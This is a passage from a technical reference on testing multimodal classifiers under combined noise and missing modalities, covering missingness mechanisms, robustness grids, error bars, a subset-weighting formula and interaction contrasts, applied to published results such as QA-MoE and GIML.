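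Filling in missing data can help when a lead has gaps but hurt when the whole lead is missing. Zheng and colleagues trained a generative model to fill in missing parts of an ECG lead from the rest of that lead, then trained three of the classifiers on the repaired PTB-XL recordings. With gaps, the repair raised average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.038. With whole leads missing, the model had no signal from the lead to use, and the repair lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.028 compared with leaving the missing leads as zeros.

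### Expected gaps and surprises

Zheng and colleagues used the same kind and rate of missingness in the training, validation and test data. Each result at 50% missingness therefore comes from a model trained at that rate, and the clean result used for comparison comes from a different model trained on clean data. This setup suits a hospital whose records are always patchy. During training, the model can learn that a flat line of zeros means "no recording" and can learn to rely on several leads.

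Liao and colleagues test a different problem, a sensor that fails without warning. They use a frozen checkpoint, which is one trained model run in every condition without retraining. The drop in accuracy therefore includes both the effect of the lost information and the model's reaction to unfamiliar zeros in its input. A model with a large drop in this test might have lost little accuracy if it had been trained with missing sensors.

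The drops in *MuteBench* also reflect the model having less to learn from in training, as well as less information at test time. Each training record gets one fixed mask, so the model never trains on the part that the mask covers. Drawing a new mask each time a record comes up in training would avoid this.

One small experiment by Zheng and colleagues comes close to a surprise test. They trained three models on PTB-XL, refitted only the final layer on clean Chapman-Shaoxing recordings, and then removed leads at the 50% rate only during testing. AUROC fell by 0.039 on average, compared with 0.022 when the same three designs were trained on Chapman-Shaoxing with leads already missing. The larger drop would be expected if surprise adds to the loss, but the models in the first test also got most of their training from a different dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of surprise.

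### Why an input is missing

Most of these tests remove inputs at random, but in a clinic, inputs are often missing for reasons related to the patient. *ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme et al., 2025) applies three standard statistical terms to missing modalities.

- Data are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the patient, as when a scanner breaks down.
- Data are missing at random if the loss depends only on information in the record. Doctors perform a breast biopsy only after an abnormal mammogram, so anyone with the mammogram can predict whether a biopsy exists. (The name is confusing, because the doctors' decision isn't random at all.)
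- Data are missing not at random if the loss depends on something that nobody recorded. This would be the case if a doctor ordered the biopsy because of a lump she felt but didn't note down.

Choi and colleagues use a toy example to show what happens when an analyst ignores the mechanism and keeps only complete records. They generate 10,000 records with two random bits and a label that is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Neither bit predicts the label by itself, so a model with only one of them should have an AUROC of 0.5. They delete the second bit and the label from 20% of the records whose first bit is 0 and from 80% of those whose first bit is 1, which leaves half the records incomplete.

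Among the complete records, the first bit is now 0 in four out of five, and in those cases the label equals the second bit. A model that sees only the second bit reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on these records. If the same overall missing rate of 50% had been applied completely at random, its AUROC would have stayed at about 0.5.

Weighting each complete record by one divided by its probability of being complete restores the original balance. Records whose first bit is 0 get a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and those whose first bit is 1 get 1/0.2, or 5. With these weights in both training and evaluation, the AUROC returns to 0.49.

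Choi and colleagues then applied the correction to 98,397 patients who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound, of whom 13% also had a chest X-ray. They asked how much the X-ray adds to the ECG in detecting structural heart disease. The share of the two tests' information about the disease that comes from the X-ray alone is about 5% without the correction and 1.8% with it.

The published components suggest this share fell mainly because the total grew. The information only the X-ray supplies rounds to 0.01 in both analyses, while the information both tests supply rises from 0.10 to 0.48. The correction also assumes the X-rays are missing at random. If doctors ordered them for reasons nobody recorded, the weights would be wrong. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that whether this happened can't be determined from the data.

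Grids of noise and missing inputs mostly avoid this bias, because the tester starts from complete records and knows exactly what the program removed. But the complete records may themselves be a biased sample. Choi and colleagues point out that LiDAR is more likely to fail in extreme weather, and that people who assemble driving datasets may discard scenes with failed sensors. A tester who deletes LiDAR at random from the remaining scenes would then measure how the model performs without LiDAR in mostly fair weather.

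Bad weather also links noise and missing inputs. Suppose the camera image is badly blurred on 10% of drives and LiDAR fails on 10%. If the faults were independent, both would occur on 1% of drives. If heavy rain causes both, they could coincide on as many as 10%, and the cell with a noisy camera and no LiDAR would then deserve ten times the weight calculated from the separate rates. Zheng and colleagues note that *MuteBench* doesn't yet cover failures that affect several inputs through a common cause.

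## Building the two-dimensional grid

A grid combines the two axes. For one trained model and one test set,

A(λ, η) = accuracy at noise intensity λ and missing rate η

where η is the chance that a given modality disappears from a given clip, with a separate draw for each modality. A(0, 0) is the clean, complete cell, and the cells A(λ, 0) and A(0, η) are the two single-fault sweeps.

### The procedure

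1. Freeze the checkpoint, so that cells differ only in their test inputs. Published results at several missing rates may not meet this condition. According to *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), a study of whether complex fusion designs are worth the trouble, the public code for an emotion-recognition model called IMDer tells users to train on complete data first and then fine-tune on the same dataset with modalities missing.

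2. Fix the levels before looking at any results. They should include λ = 0 and η = 0, so that the grid contains both sweeps. It also matters whether the model met these levels in training. Meng and Wei trained on some noise levels and tested on others, and found that GIML lost little accuracy while two rival models, TMDC and T2DR, lost noticeably more. (A tester can also run selected cells only, as in *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which uses 29 joint cells, or 46 in an extended version.)

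3. Draw the masks and the noise once for the whole grid. For each clip and modality, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and removes the modality in every cell where η is larger than that number. A clip that lacks its voice at 20% then also lacks it at 30%. In the same way, one set of bell-curve draws, multiplied by λσ, can serve every noise level. With fresh draws in each cell, part of the difference between neighbouring cells would come from different clips losing different inputs.

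4. Reuse the same draws for every model. In *Sparsely Multimodal Data Fusion* (2024), a comparison of three fusion designs, the program removes modalities before training starts, so every run uses the same incomplete data. Zheng and colleagues remove inputs as the data loads, which lets one stored copy serve every missing rate. The second method saves space, but the program should derive each draw from a fixed seed and the clip's identifier. Otherwise a model that loads the clips in a different order may get different masks.

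5. Repeat the test over several draws and several training seeds. (A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and a new training seed produces different weights.) New draws measure how much a cell depends on which inputs happened to vanish. New training seeds measure how much it depends on one lucky or unlucky training run.

6. Store the result for every clip in every cell, with the clip's identifier, the modalities removed, the prediction and the correct label. For 744 clips, 64 cells, five draws and three training seeds, this comes to 714,240 rows, which is a small file. It is much more useful than 64 averages.

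### How precise one cell is

A test set is a sample, and a different sample of similar clips would give a somewhat different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent items as

√(a(1 − a) / n)

At 60% accuracy on the 744 CREMA-D test clips, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 744), or 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends 3.5 points either way. On the 1,900 test clips of Kinetics-Sounds, the standard error would be 1.1 points. Reducing it to half a point would take 9,600 clips.

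The standard error of 1.8 points may be too small, because the clips aren't fully independent. *Adaptive Redundancy Regulation for Balanced Multimodal Information Refinement* (2025) describes the 744 test clips as a random split of recordings by 91 actors, or about eight per actor. If some actors are easier to classify than others, eight clips of one actor carry less information than eight clips of different people. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. If results for clips of the same actor had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error on CREMA-D would rise from 1.8 to about 2.4 points. A random split also puts nearly every actor in both the training and the test data, so the grid gives little evidence of how the model handles people it wasn't trained on.

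Sampling error limits how fine the grid can usefully be. If a tester has only each cell's average accuracy, with a standard error of 1.8 points, the difference between two cells has a standard error of √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The difference must then be about 5 points to be significant at the 5% level. If accuracy falls by 20 points along an axis, the tester can distinguish only about five levels.

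Storing the result for each clip makes it possible to detect much smaller changes in accuracy. Suppose that at the next noise level the model gets 30 clips wrong that it had right before, and 10 right that it had wrong. Accuracy falls by 20 clips, or 2.7 percentage points. Since the other 704 clips didn't change, the standard error of the difference is about √(30 + 10) / 744, or 0.85 points. The fall is clearly real, although comparing the two averages alone would not have been enough to establish it.

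More random draws also help, but only up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance of a language model's score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. A frozen classifier normally gives one answer per clip, but in a degraded cell the random masks have the same effect as prediction noise, because the classifier can label a clip correctly under one mask and incorrectly under another. Averaging over draws reduces this variance but not the data noise.

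Miller works through a case in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Four draws halve the variance, and no number of draws can reduce it by more than two thirds. On 744 clips, four draws would lower the standard error from 1.8 points to 1.3, and more draws could not lower it below about 1.1. Wang criticises benchmarks that report only the spread between repeated runs, because every run uses the same questions. Pairing and averaging work best together. Wang calculates that on a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart using single, unpaired scores, but by only 2 to 4 points using both methods.

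### The QA-MoE grid

In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a complete grid for one frozen checkpoint of QA-MoE on CMU-MOSI. They damage each modality by the rule

damaged input = (1 − I) × (clean input + ε)

where ε is the noise and I is 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise. When I is 1, the whole bracket becomes zero, so a missing modality loses its noise along with its content. For text, word deletion takes the place of ε, but missing text is likewise all zeros.

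Under this rule, noise reaches only the modalities that are present. In joint cells at η = 70%, only 30% of the modality slots carry any noise, so raising λ changes fewer inputs. Removing a badly damaged modality may even help the model, because zeros replace misleading values. This grid doesn't include other faults, such as a broken microphone that produces loud hiss.

Zhu and colleagues define three protocols. Protocol I varies the missing rate η without noise, which gives one edge of the grid. Protocol II varies λ with nothing missing, which gives the other. Protocol III draws both λ and η at random, so it mixes cells from across the grid. The table gives the published 7-class accuracies, in per cent, with λ down the side and η across the top.

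| λ | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 54.50 | 54.20 | 52.60 | 49.25 | 43.06 | 39.31 | 35.69 | 34.69 |
| 0.1 | 54.27 | 53.98 | 51.79 | 48.31 | 42.38 | 38.85 | 34.94 | 32.34 |
| 0.2 | 51.31 | 51.60 | 49.27 | 46.65 | 41.44 | 37.90 | 34.40 | 31.55 |
| 0.3 | 46.65 | 46.79 | 44.61 | 43.15 | 40.38 | 36.94 | 33.23 | 32.80 |
| 0.4 | 41.98 | 42.27 | 40.67 | 38.92 | 37.17 | 37.32 | 32.59 | 31.03 |
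| 0.5 | 38.63 | 39.07 | 37.76 | 35.71 | 34.11 | 35.57 | 31.71 | 28.53 |
| 0.6 | 32.36 | 32.94 | 31.63 | 32.22 | 30.32 | 31.92 | 31.20 | 27.47 |
| 0.7 | 31.92 | 33.38 | 32.36 | 31.05 | 30.03 | 29.59 | 31.34 | 26.88 |

Zhu and colleagues mark the cell at λ = 0.3 and η = 20% with a star on their heat map of these values, as an example of a compound defect. Accuracy there is 44.61%, 9.9 points below the clean cell. If each modality disappears independently, about 51% of the clips in that cell keep all three modalities and 1% keep none. The remaining voice and face features have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB, and about 56% of all words remain (0.8 × 0.7).

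The values also hint at the size of the test set. To two decimal places, 39 of the 64 equal a whole number of correct clips out of 686, where chance would produce four or five such matches, so the test set almost certainly has 686 clips. The other 25 values match no whole number. Some of them may be averages over several draws or over batches of clips, but that can't be the whole story for the clean cell, which involves no random draw. (Its 54.50% could simply be 374 out of 686, or 54.52%, after rounding to one decimal.)

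With 686 clips, the standard error of most cells is between 1.8 and 1.9 points. Of the seven steps down the 0% column, only the 6.3-point fall between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 is large enough to be significant from the averages alone. The overall decline is clear, but many of the smaller differences between neighbouring cells could be due to chance.

One such difference is that accuracy rises by up to 1.5 points when η goes from 0% to 10% in all six rows with λ of 0.2 or more. Replacing damaged inputs with zeros may help, but the rise could also be chance. The six rows aren't independent confirmations, because they contain the same clips and possibly the same masks. Zhu and colleagues ran all their experiments with a single fixed seed, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

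They also conclude that a single QA-MoE checkpoint can handle arbitrary, unseen intensities. They designed its training for this purpose, drawing λ and η uniformly between 0 and 1 for each batch of clips. The grid stops at 0.7 on both axes and uses the same kinds of damage as the training, so it only tests levels within the training range. Meng and Wei's test, which leaves some levels out of training, would be better evidence for the claim.

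### What a mixed score averages

Accuracy on a Protocol III test set is a weighted average of cells. If a share w(λ, η) of the clips gets each combination of settings, regardless of what the clips contain, the expected accuracy is

Σ w(λ, η) × A(λ, η)

with weights that sum to one. The score depends heavily on these weights. With equal weights on all 64 cells, QA-MoE scores 38.6%. The 16 mildest cells, where λ is at most 0.3 and η at most 30%, average 49.9%. The 16 harshest, where both settings are higher than that, average 31.7%. The model is the same in all three cases.

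Zhu and colleagues report that QA-MoE scores 54.5% on their mixed test set, but they don't specify the joint distribution of noise and missing inputs in it. That score equals the one in the clean cell, which is the highest of the 64. A weighted average of these cells can reach 54.5% only if all the weight is on the clean cell. Either the mixed test set was almost undamaged, or its score comes from a different checkpoint or procedure. In both cases, the score shouldn't count as evidence about joint faults.

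### A shortcut through the subsets

For a frozen checkpoint, a tester doesn't have to run every missing rate. Take a model with M modalities that disappear independently with probability η. The chance that exactly the set S survives in a given clip is (1 − η) multiplied by itself once for every surviving modality, times η multiplied by itself once for every lost one. In symbols, with |S| for the number of modalities in S, it is

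(1 − η)^|S| × η^(M − |S|)

Let A_S(λ) be the subset accuracy, measured by giving the model only the modalities in S for every clip, with noise λ. Since the losses have nothing to do with the content of the clips, the clips that end up with S are a random sample of the test set, and their expected accuracy is A_S(λ). Adding up all the subsets, including the empty one, gives

A(λ, η) = Σ_S (1 − η)^|S| × η^(M − |S|) × A_S(λ)

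Mathematicians call this kind of expression a multilinear extension. Liao and colleagues published the version for clean inputs, which leaves out the case where every sensor fails and rescales the other weights to sum to one. Putting their 15 subset scores for CMNeXt into the formula with a 5% failure chance gives 63.38, the figure they report. The version for noisy inputs is original to this reference and also requires that the noise in the surviving modalities not depend on which others are missing.

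The two invented emotion recognisers from the introduction show how the formula works. Both score 70% with the voice and a noisy face, but with the noisy face alone A scores 60% and B scores 35%. Suppose that both also score 60% with the voice alone and 17% with nothing. At η = 20%, the accuracies with a noisy face are

A: 0.64 × 70 + 0.16 × 60 + 0.16 × 60 + 0.04 × 17 = 64.7%

B: 0.64 × 70 + 0.16 × 35 + 0.16 × 60 + 0.04 × 17 = 60.7%

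A 25-point gap in one subset shrinks to 4 points in the grid cell because only 16% of the clips are in that subset. A tester could easily miss a gap that small on a small test set, so the subset accuracies are worth publishing even when the grid is complete.

Three modalities have seven non-empty subsets, so testing them at eight noise levels takes 56 runs, plus one for the empty set if missing inputs carry no noise. That is slightly fewer than the 64 cells in Zhu and colleagues' grid, and the results give the accuracy at every missing rate, including 5% or 33%. The tester can also give each modality its own missing rate η, using 1 − η as its factor when it survives and η when it is lost. A car maker could calculate the accuracy for a camera that fails on 1% of drives and a LiDAR that fails on 4% without running the model again. But the 12 leads of an ECG have 4,095 non-empty subsets, so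 random masks are the only practical choice.

The subset method also removes the chance variation that comes from the masks, though the data noise remains. Each clip's result is its expected score over all masks, instead of right or wrong under one random mask. Miller recommends a similar step for language models: using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead of grading one sampled answer.

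Under the formula, accuracy at a fixed λ is also a polynomial in η of degree at most M. With three modalities, the whole curve depends on only four numbers, the average accuracies with three, two, one and no modalities present. The accuracies at the eight missing rates in Zhu and colleagues' grid therefore contain at most four independent quantities per noise level, if their clips lose modalities independently, as the damage rule implies.

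The program may have removed words less often than voice and face. Without noise, accuracy falls by only 0.3 points when η rises to 10%, although the words should then be missing from a tenth of the clips. If losing the voice or face doesn't help on average, accuracy on the clips without words can fall by no more than about 3 points. In QA-MoE's separate subset tests, removing the words lowers 2-class accuracy by 24 points, so a 7-class loss of 3 points would be surprisingly small. Chance might explain part of this, since only about 69 clips lose their words. Published 7-class accuracies for the same checkpoint on each subset would show which explanation is right.

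### When the shortcut fails

If the tester retrains the model at each missing rate, A_S changes with η and the formula no longer applies. Zhu and colleagues also ran such a test. At a 70% missing rate, the retrained QA-MoE scored 30.5%, against 34.7% for the frozen checkpoint in the grid, so results from one kind of test can't fill gaps in the other.

The formula also fails if whether an input is missing depends on the clip. Suppose a model gets 90% right in bright scenes and 70% in dark ones, but 60% in either without the camera. Half the scenes are dark. If the camera fails at random on 20% of all scenes, the formula correctly gives 76%. If it fails only in the dark, on 40% of the dark scenes, the overall missing rate is still 20%, but accuracy is 78% because the camera improves accuracy less in dark scenes. Failures that come in groups, such as a power cut that takes out several sensors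 at once, also change how often each combination of inputs occurs. The subset accuracies can still be used for these failures if they are weighted by the observed frequency of each combination instead of the independent probabilities.

Requiring at least one modality to remain changes the weights. If the program excludes empty clips, the tester drops the empty set from the sum and divides the rest by 1 − η^M. If it puts back one modality at random, the empty set's weight is split equally among the single-modality subsets. The missing rate may also be defined differently. In *Senti-iFusion* (2025), a sentiment model for incomplete inputs, a missing rate of 1.0 means that every clip lacks at least one modality, and the results at that rate cover six patterns of remaining modalities. Putting η = 1 into the formula would instead describe a test set with no inputs.

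The last restriction is that the formula is exact only for metrics that are averages over clips, such as accuracy and mean absolute error. It isn't exact for F1, AUROC or mIoU, which depend on the whole test set at once. Liao and colleagues' expected mIoU is a valid average of 15 scores, but the mIoU of one long drive with random sensor failures could differ from it.

### What a heat map can hide

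A heat map shows the whole grid at a glance, but the colour scale affects how large the differences look. If each model's map is scaled to its own lowest and highest values, the same colour can mean 45% on one map and 30% on another. A scale that changes hue abruptly creates visible edges where accuracy changes gradually, and one that runs from 0% to 100% can make a ten-point loss almost invisible.

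QA-MoE's map is flat only in the corner where λ is at most 0.1 and η at most 20%, although Zhu and colleagues describe the map as a plateau. The starred cell is in the middle of a slope, where accuracy falls from 49.3% to 44.6% to 40.7% down the column as λ rises from 0.2 to 0.4. They describe the map of a rival, SAM-LML, as a cliff. They give its accuracy at the star, 35.5%, but no full table, so a reader has to estimate the other cells from their colours.

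Interpolating colours between measured cells can also hide how accuracy changes between them. The 6.3-point fall between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 may be gradual or may happen at one threshold, and a smooth surface looks the same in both cases. Interpolating along the missing-rate axis is safer because, for a frozen model whose inputs go missing independently, the true accuracy curve is a polynomial in the missing rate.

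For the same reason, a smooth decline along that axis is not evidence that a model is robust. A model might score 55% with the words and 15% without them, whatever other inputs it has. It loses 40 points whenever the words are missing, yet its average accuracy falls by a steady 4 points for each 10-point rise in the missing rate. Zhu and colleagues cite the smooth gradient of their map as a sign of graceful degradation rather than abrupt failure, but this model would produce the same kind of gradient along the missing-rate axis.

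A cell's accuracy can also be misleadingly high because the model gives most inputs the same common label. In the *Senti-iFusion* tests, an older model called Self-MM did this at a missing rate of 0.9, labelling most clips as weakly negative, which is often the right label. On a heat map, this looks like robustness. Counting how often each label appears in the stored predictions would reveal the problem.

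## When the joint loss differs from the sum of the separate losses

The two invented emotion recognisers from the introduction, A and B, both score 80% on clean, complete clips. Each loses 10 points when the face is noisy and 15 when the voice is missing. If the joint loss were the sum of these two losses, both would score 55% with a noisy face and no voice. Instead, A scores 60%, which is 5 points higher, and B scores 35%, which is 20 points lower.

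The interaction contrast is this difference, calculated from four cells of the grid:

I = A(0, 0) − A(λ, 0) − A(0, η) + A(λ, η)

The joint loss is A(0, 0) − A(λ, η). The additive expectation is the loss from noise alone plus the loss from missing inputs alone, and I is this sum minus the joint loss. The joint loss is larger than the sum (super-additive) when I is negative, as for B (−20), and smaller (sub-additive) when I is positive, as for A (+5).

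*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tests how combined instructions affect language models that write code, uses the same sign convention. Medical papers may use a different one. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the same arithmetic for two treatments, but a positive value is bad if the outcome is a death rate.

### Noise losses with and without missing inputs

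Regrouping the four terms shows what the contrast measures:

I = [A(0, 0) − A(λ, 0)] − [A(0, η) − A(λ, η)]

The first bracket is the noise loss when every input is present, and the second is the noise loss at missing rate η. Under the subset formula from the previous section, accuracy at any missing rate is a weighted average of the subset accuracies. The second bracket is therefore a weighted average too. If L_S is the noise loss when only the modalities in S are available, and P(S) is the chance that exactly those survive, then

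I = L_all − Σ_S P(S) × L_S

The joint loss is greater than the sum of the separate losses exactly when noise reduces accuracy more, on average, with inputs missing than with all inputs present. Clips that keep every input add nothing to the difference, because their noise loss is L_all, the noise loss with all inputs present. This result holds under the same conditions as the subset formula.

The next table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a two-way choice with two inputs.

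| Inputs available | Clean | Noisy | Noise loss | Share of clips at η = 0.4 | Share of clips at η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 85 | 5 | 36% | 1% |
| First only | 80 | 65 | 15 | 24% | 9% |
| Second only | 70 | 60 | 10 | 24% | 9% |
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 16% | 81% |

At η = 0.4, the average noise loss is 0.36 × 5 + 0.24 × 15 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.16 × 0 = 7.8 points. The noise loss with both inputs present is 5 points, so the contrast is 5 − 7.8 = −2.8 and the joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses. At η = 0.9, the average noise loss falls to 2.3 points, so the contrast is +2.7 and the joint loss is smaller than the sum.

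The model hasn't become more robust between these two cells. At η = 0.9, 81% of the clips have no input, so the model can only guess. Noise can't lower its accuracy on those clips any further, which pulls the average noise loss towards zero. For this model, the contrast is 20η² − 15η, which is negative below a missing rate of 75% and positive above it.

If the tester excludes empty clips, the contrast no longer changes sign. It becomes −15η/(1 + η), which is −4.3 at η = 0.4 and −7.1 at η = 0.9. At a high missing rate, the same checkpoint with the same noise can therefore look better or worse than additive, depending on whether the test includes empty clips. A paper that reports a contrast has to state whether it included them.

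### Contrasts from the GIML results

In July 2026, Meng and Wei published accuracies for noisy inputs with and without a missing modality, which is enough to calculate the difference between the joint loss and the sum of the separate losses for real models. GIML represents each modality by a mean and a variance for every coordinate. Training pushes the means to carry the information the task needs and the variances to match the intensity of the noise. GIML's noise estimator uses only the variances. Half the training data is clean and half is masked.

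The experiments compare GIML with TMDC and T2DR, two models that deal with damage and absence in separate stages. Each model gets the sound and one video frame on CREMA-D, and the sound and three frames on Kinetics-Sounds. The noise is masking, and the relevant results are for none or half of the values masked, with both modalities, sound only, or pictures only. In the single-modality conditions, the tester removes the other modality from every clip, so these are subset accuracies. Each contrast is the accuracy lost to masking with both modalities minus the accuracy lost to masking with one.

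| Dataset and model | Noise loss, both inputs | Noise loss, sound only | Noise loss, pictures only | Contrast, pictures missing | Contrast, sound missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, TMDC | 5.30 | 4.06 | 5.12 | +1.24 | +0.18 |
| CREMA-D, T2DR | 5.24 | 3.54 | 6.32 | +1.70 | −1.08 |
| CREMA-D, GIML | 6.14 | 5.33 | 5.08 | +0.81 | +1.06 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, TMDC | 2.32 | 1.43 | 3.39 | +0.89 | −1.07 |
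| Kinetics-Sounds, T2DR | 2.42 | 4.33 | 4.05 | −1.91 | −1.63 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, GIML | 5.97 | 3.86 | 5.13 | +2.11 | +0.84 |

The contrasts run from −1.08 to +1.70 on CREMA-D and from −1.91 to +2.11 on Kinetics-Sounds. Eight are positive and four negative.

All twelve are smaller than their standard errors. A contrast combines four accuracies, so treating the cells as independent samples gives a standard error of

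√(Σ a(1 − a) / n)

where the sum runs over the four accuracies. This is about 3.6 points for the 744 test clips of CREMA-D and just under 2.3 for the 1,900 of Kinetics-Sounds. A contrast on CREMA-D would have to reach about 7 points to be significant at the 5% level. To make a 2-point contrast significant, a tester would need about 10,000 clips. Clinical researchers have the same difficulty, and Walter and Belo warn that trials of two treatments frequently have too little statistical power to detect interactions.

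The cells aren't really independent, because they contain the same clips. With stored results, the tester can calculate the contrast for each clip, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

d = c(0, 0) − c(λ, 0) − c(0, η) + c(λ, η)

The contrast is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If every pair of cells had a correlation of 0.6, the standard error on CREMA-D would fall from 3.6 to 2.3 points. The published averages are not enough for this calculation.

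Differences between training runs add further uncertainty. The paper gives one accuracy per cell and doesn't report how much accuracy varies over repeated runs. Meng and Wei did train GIML on CREMA-D with four weights on the single-modality part of its training objective. With the sound missing, the contrast is +1.06 for the weight used in the results above, and −1.77, −2.52 and −2.96 for the other three. When they retrained all three models on only three masking levels, two of the twelve contrasts changed sign, and GIML's contrast on CREMA-D with the pictures missing rose from +0.81 to +3.34.

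These results therefore give no evidence either way on whether noise and absence compound each other, but they do make a very large effect unlikely. The most negative 95% interval on CREMA-D, for T2DR without sound, extends to about −8 points, so a 20-point shortfall like recogniser B's would be hard to reconcile with the data. This conclusion applies only to masking at 50%, a kind of damage that was included in all three models' training.

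### Lost backup and removed noise

A contrast near zero can result from two effects that offset each other. When the pictures disappear from a noisy clip, the model can't use them to compensate for the damaged sound, so the noise in the sound does more harm. But the noise in the pictures disappears too.

Meng and Wei also tested half-masked sound with only 10% of the picture values masked, which allows a rough separation of the two effects. On CREMA-D, this lowers GIML's accuracy by 1.30 points. The same damage to the sound lowers accuracy by 5.33 points when there are no pictures, so losing the pictures as a backup accounts for 1.30 − 5.33, or −4.03 points. Masking half of both modalities lowers accuracy by 6.14 points, so the heavier picture masking accounts for 6.14 − 1.30, or 4.84 points, and this loss disappears when the pictures are missing. The two parts add up to the contrast of +0.81.

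| Dataset and model | Lost backup | Removed noise | Contrast, pictures missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, TMDC | −3.44 | +4.68 | +1.24 |
| CREMA-D, T2DR | −3.06 | +4.76 | +1.70 |
| CREMA-D, GIML | −4.03 | +4.84 | +0.81 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, TMDC | −1.58 | +2.47 | +0.89 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, T2DR | −4.30 | +2.39 | −1.91 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, GIML | −1.11 | +3.22 | +2.11 |

The lost-backup part is negative for every model on both datasets. None of the six values is significant alone, and they share test clips, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The light masking of the pictures probably makes the values slightly too close to zero. When the sound is missing instead, the same calculation gives values between −2.2 and +0.7, four of them negative.

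The lost-backup column is also a contrast, but it describes a different fault, in which the microphone is noisy throughout and the camera either works well or fails. The last column describes noise in everything that still works. An engineer worried about a noisy cabin and an unreliable camera needs the lost-backup figure, which for these models suggests compound failure even where the grid's own contrast is positive. Most grids, including Zhu and colleagues', apply noise to every modality that is present, so they contain only the figure in the last column.

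The two effects can be much larger with unfamiliar noise. Meng and Wei also tested the mask-trained models on Gaussian noise with a variance of 2 in each modality. On CREMA-D, TMDC loses 29.1 points when both inputs are noisy but only 1.2 when it has just the noisy picture, a contrast of +27.9. Nearly all the harm came from the noisy sound and disappeared when the sound was removed. GIML loses 20.1 points with both inputs noisy and 29.2 with noisy sound alone, a contrast of −9.1, because it can no longer use the picture.

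The direction of these two effects is easy to explain, but their size is less certain. Oddly, when the variance of the picture noise increases from 2 to 5 and the sound noise stays the same, TMDC's accuracy rises from 37.9% to 45.8% and GIML's from 54.1% to 61.8%. The paper also gives two different figures for GIML's accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds with noisy sound alone, 34.89% in one table and 45.23% in another.

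### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

How much one modality can back up another depends on what each contributes to the answer. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) brought into this field a method from information theory that splits the information two inputs give about a label into four parts. Redundancy is the information both inputs carry, each input's uniqueness is the information only it carries, and synergy is the information that emerges only when both are present.

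Choi and colleagues' two-bit example is pure synergy, because only both bits together reveal the label. Among real datasets, Liang, Cheng and colleagues estimate high synergy for sarcasm, which often lies in a contradiction between words and tone (0.30 bits of synergy, against 0.14 of redundancy). For sentiment in CMU-MOSEI, they estimate 0.49 bits unique to the words, 0.26 redundant and 0.04 synergistic.

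An invented example shows how each kind of information affects the contrast. A model makes a two-way choice from two inputs, and noise has a 40 per cent chance of wiping out each input that is present. The model detects when this happens and makes the best possible use of whatever is left. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

| Where the answer is | Both, clean | Both, noisy | One missing, clean | One missing, noisy | Contrast |
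|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In either input (redundancy) | 100 | 92 | 100 | 80 | −12 |
| In the first input, second missing | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| In the first input, first missing | 100 | 80 | 50 | 50 | +20 |
| Only in the combination (synergy) | 100 | 68 | 50 | 50 | +32 |

When two inputs are redundant, the model has to guess only if noise destroys both, which happens in 16% of clips. If one input is missing, the model has to guess whenever noise destroys the other, which happens in 40%. Each fault seems harmless when tested alone because a backup remains, and the damage appears when both faults occur together. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises a common view that redundant information provides robustness. This holds for one fault at a time, which is why separate sweeps can underestimate the joint loss.

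Synergy has the opposite effect on the contrast. When a model needs both inputs, losing one is enough to reduce it to guessing, and noise can't make it any worse. Adding the separate losses then counts the same failure twice, so the contrast can be positive even when a single fault is enough to make the model fail.

*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) found this pattern in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. When both the lighting and the camera view are altered, it estimates that correcting the lighting alone would lower the risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the view alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. Altered lighting by itself therefore adds 0.67 to the risk, and an altered view by itself adds 0.82. The additive expectation is 1.49, which is impossible for a probability. The estimated joint increase is only 0.86, so the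 contrast is strongly sub-additive, but the robot is still too unreliable to depend on under both changes.

Liang, Cheng and colleagues also compared these quantities with the loss from a missing modality. Across their models, the loss had a correlation of 0.8 with the missing modality's uniqueness. Some models had a large loss even though the missing modality had little unique information. When uniqueness was at most 0.05, the loss had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy. This fits the table above, where removing one of two redundant clean inputs causes no loss. The researchers didn't combine missing inputs with noise, so the link from redundancy to a negative contrast is an inference that still needs a direct test.

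The sign of the contrast depends on the model as well as the data, because a model may not use all the information in its inputs. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) argues that models favour some types of interaction over others. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) found that designs with more explicit links between modalities tend to lose more accuracy when one modality is missing. Two models trained on the same clips can therefore have contrasts of opposite sign, even if the words and faces in those clips largely carry the same information.

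### When there is little left to lose

Low accuracy can produce a positive contrast without any of these mechanisms. On MVSA-Single, a set of social media posts with text and images, labeled positive, negative or neutral, Meng and Wei's three models score between 49% and 51% from the images alone. Masking half of each image changes their accuracy by at most about half a point. When the models have both text and image, the same masking lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points, so the contrasts with the text missing are between +6.0 and +8.7.

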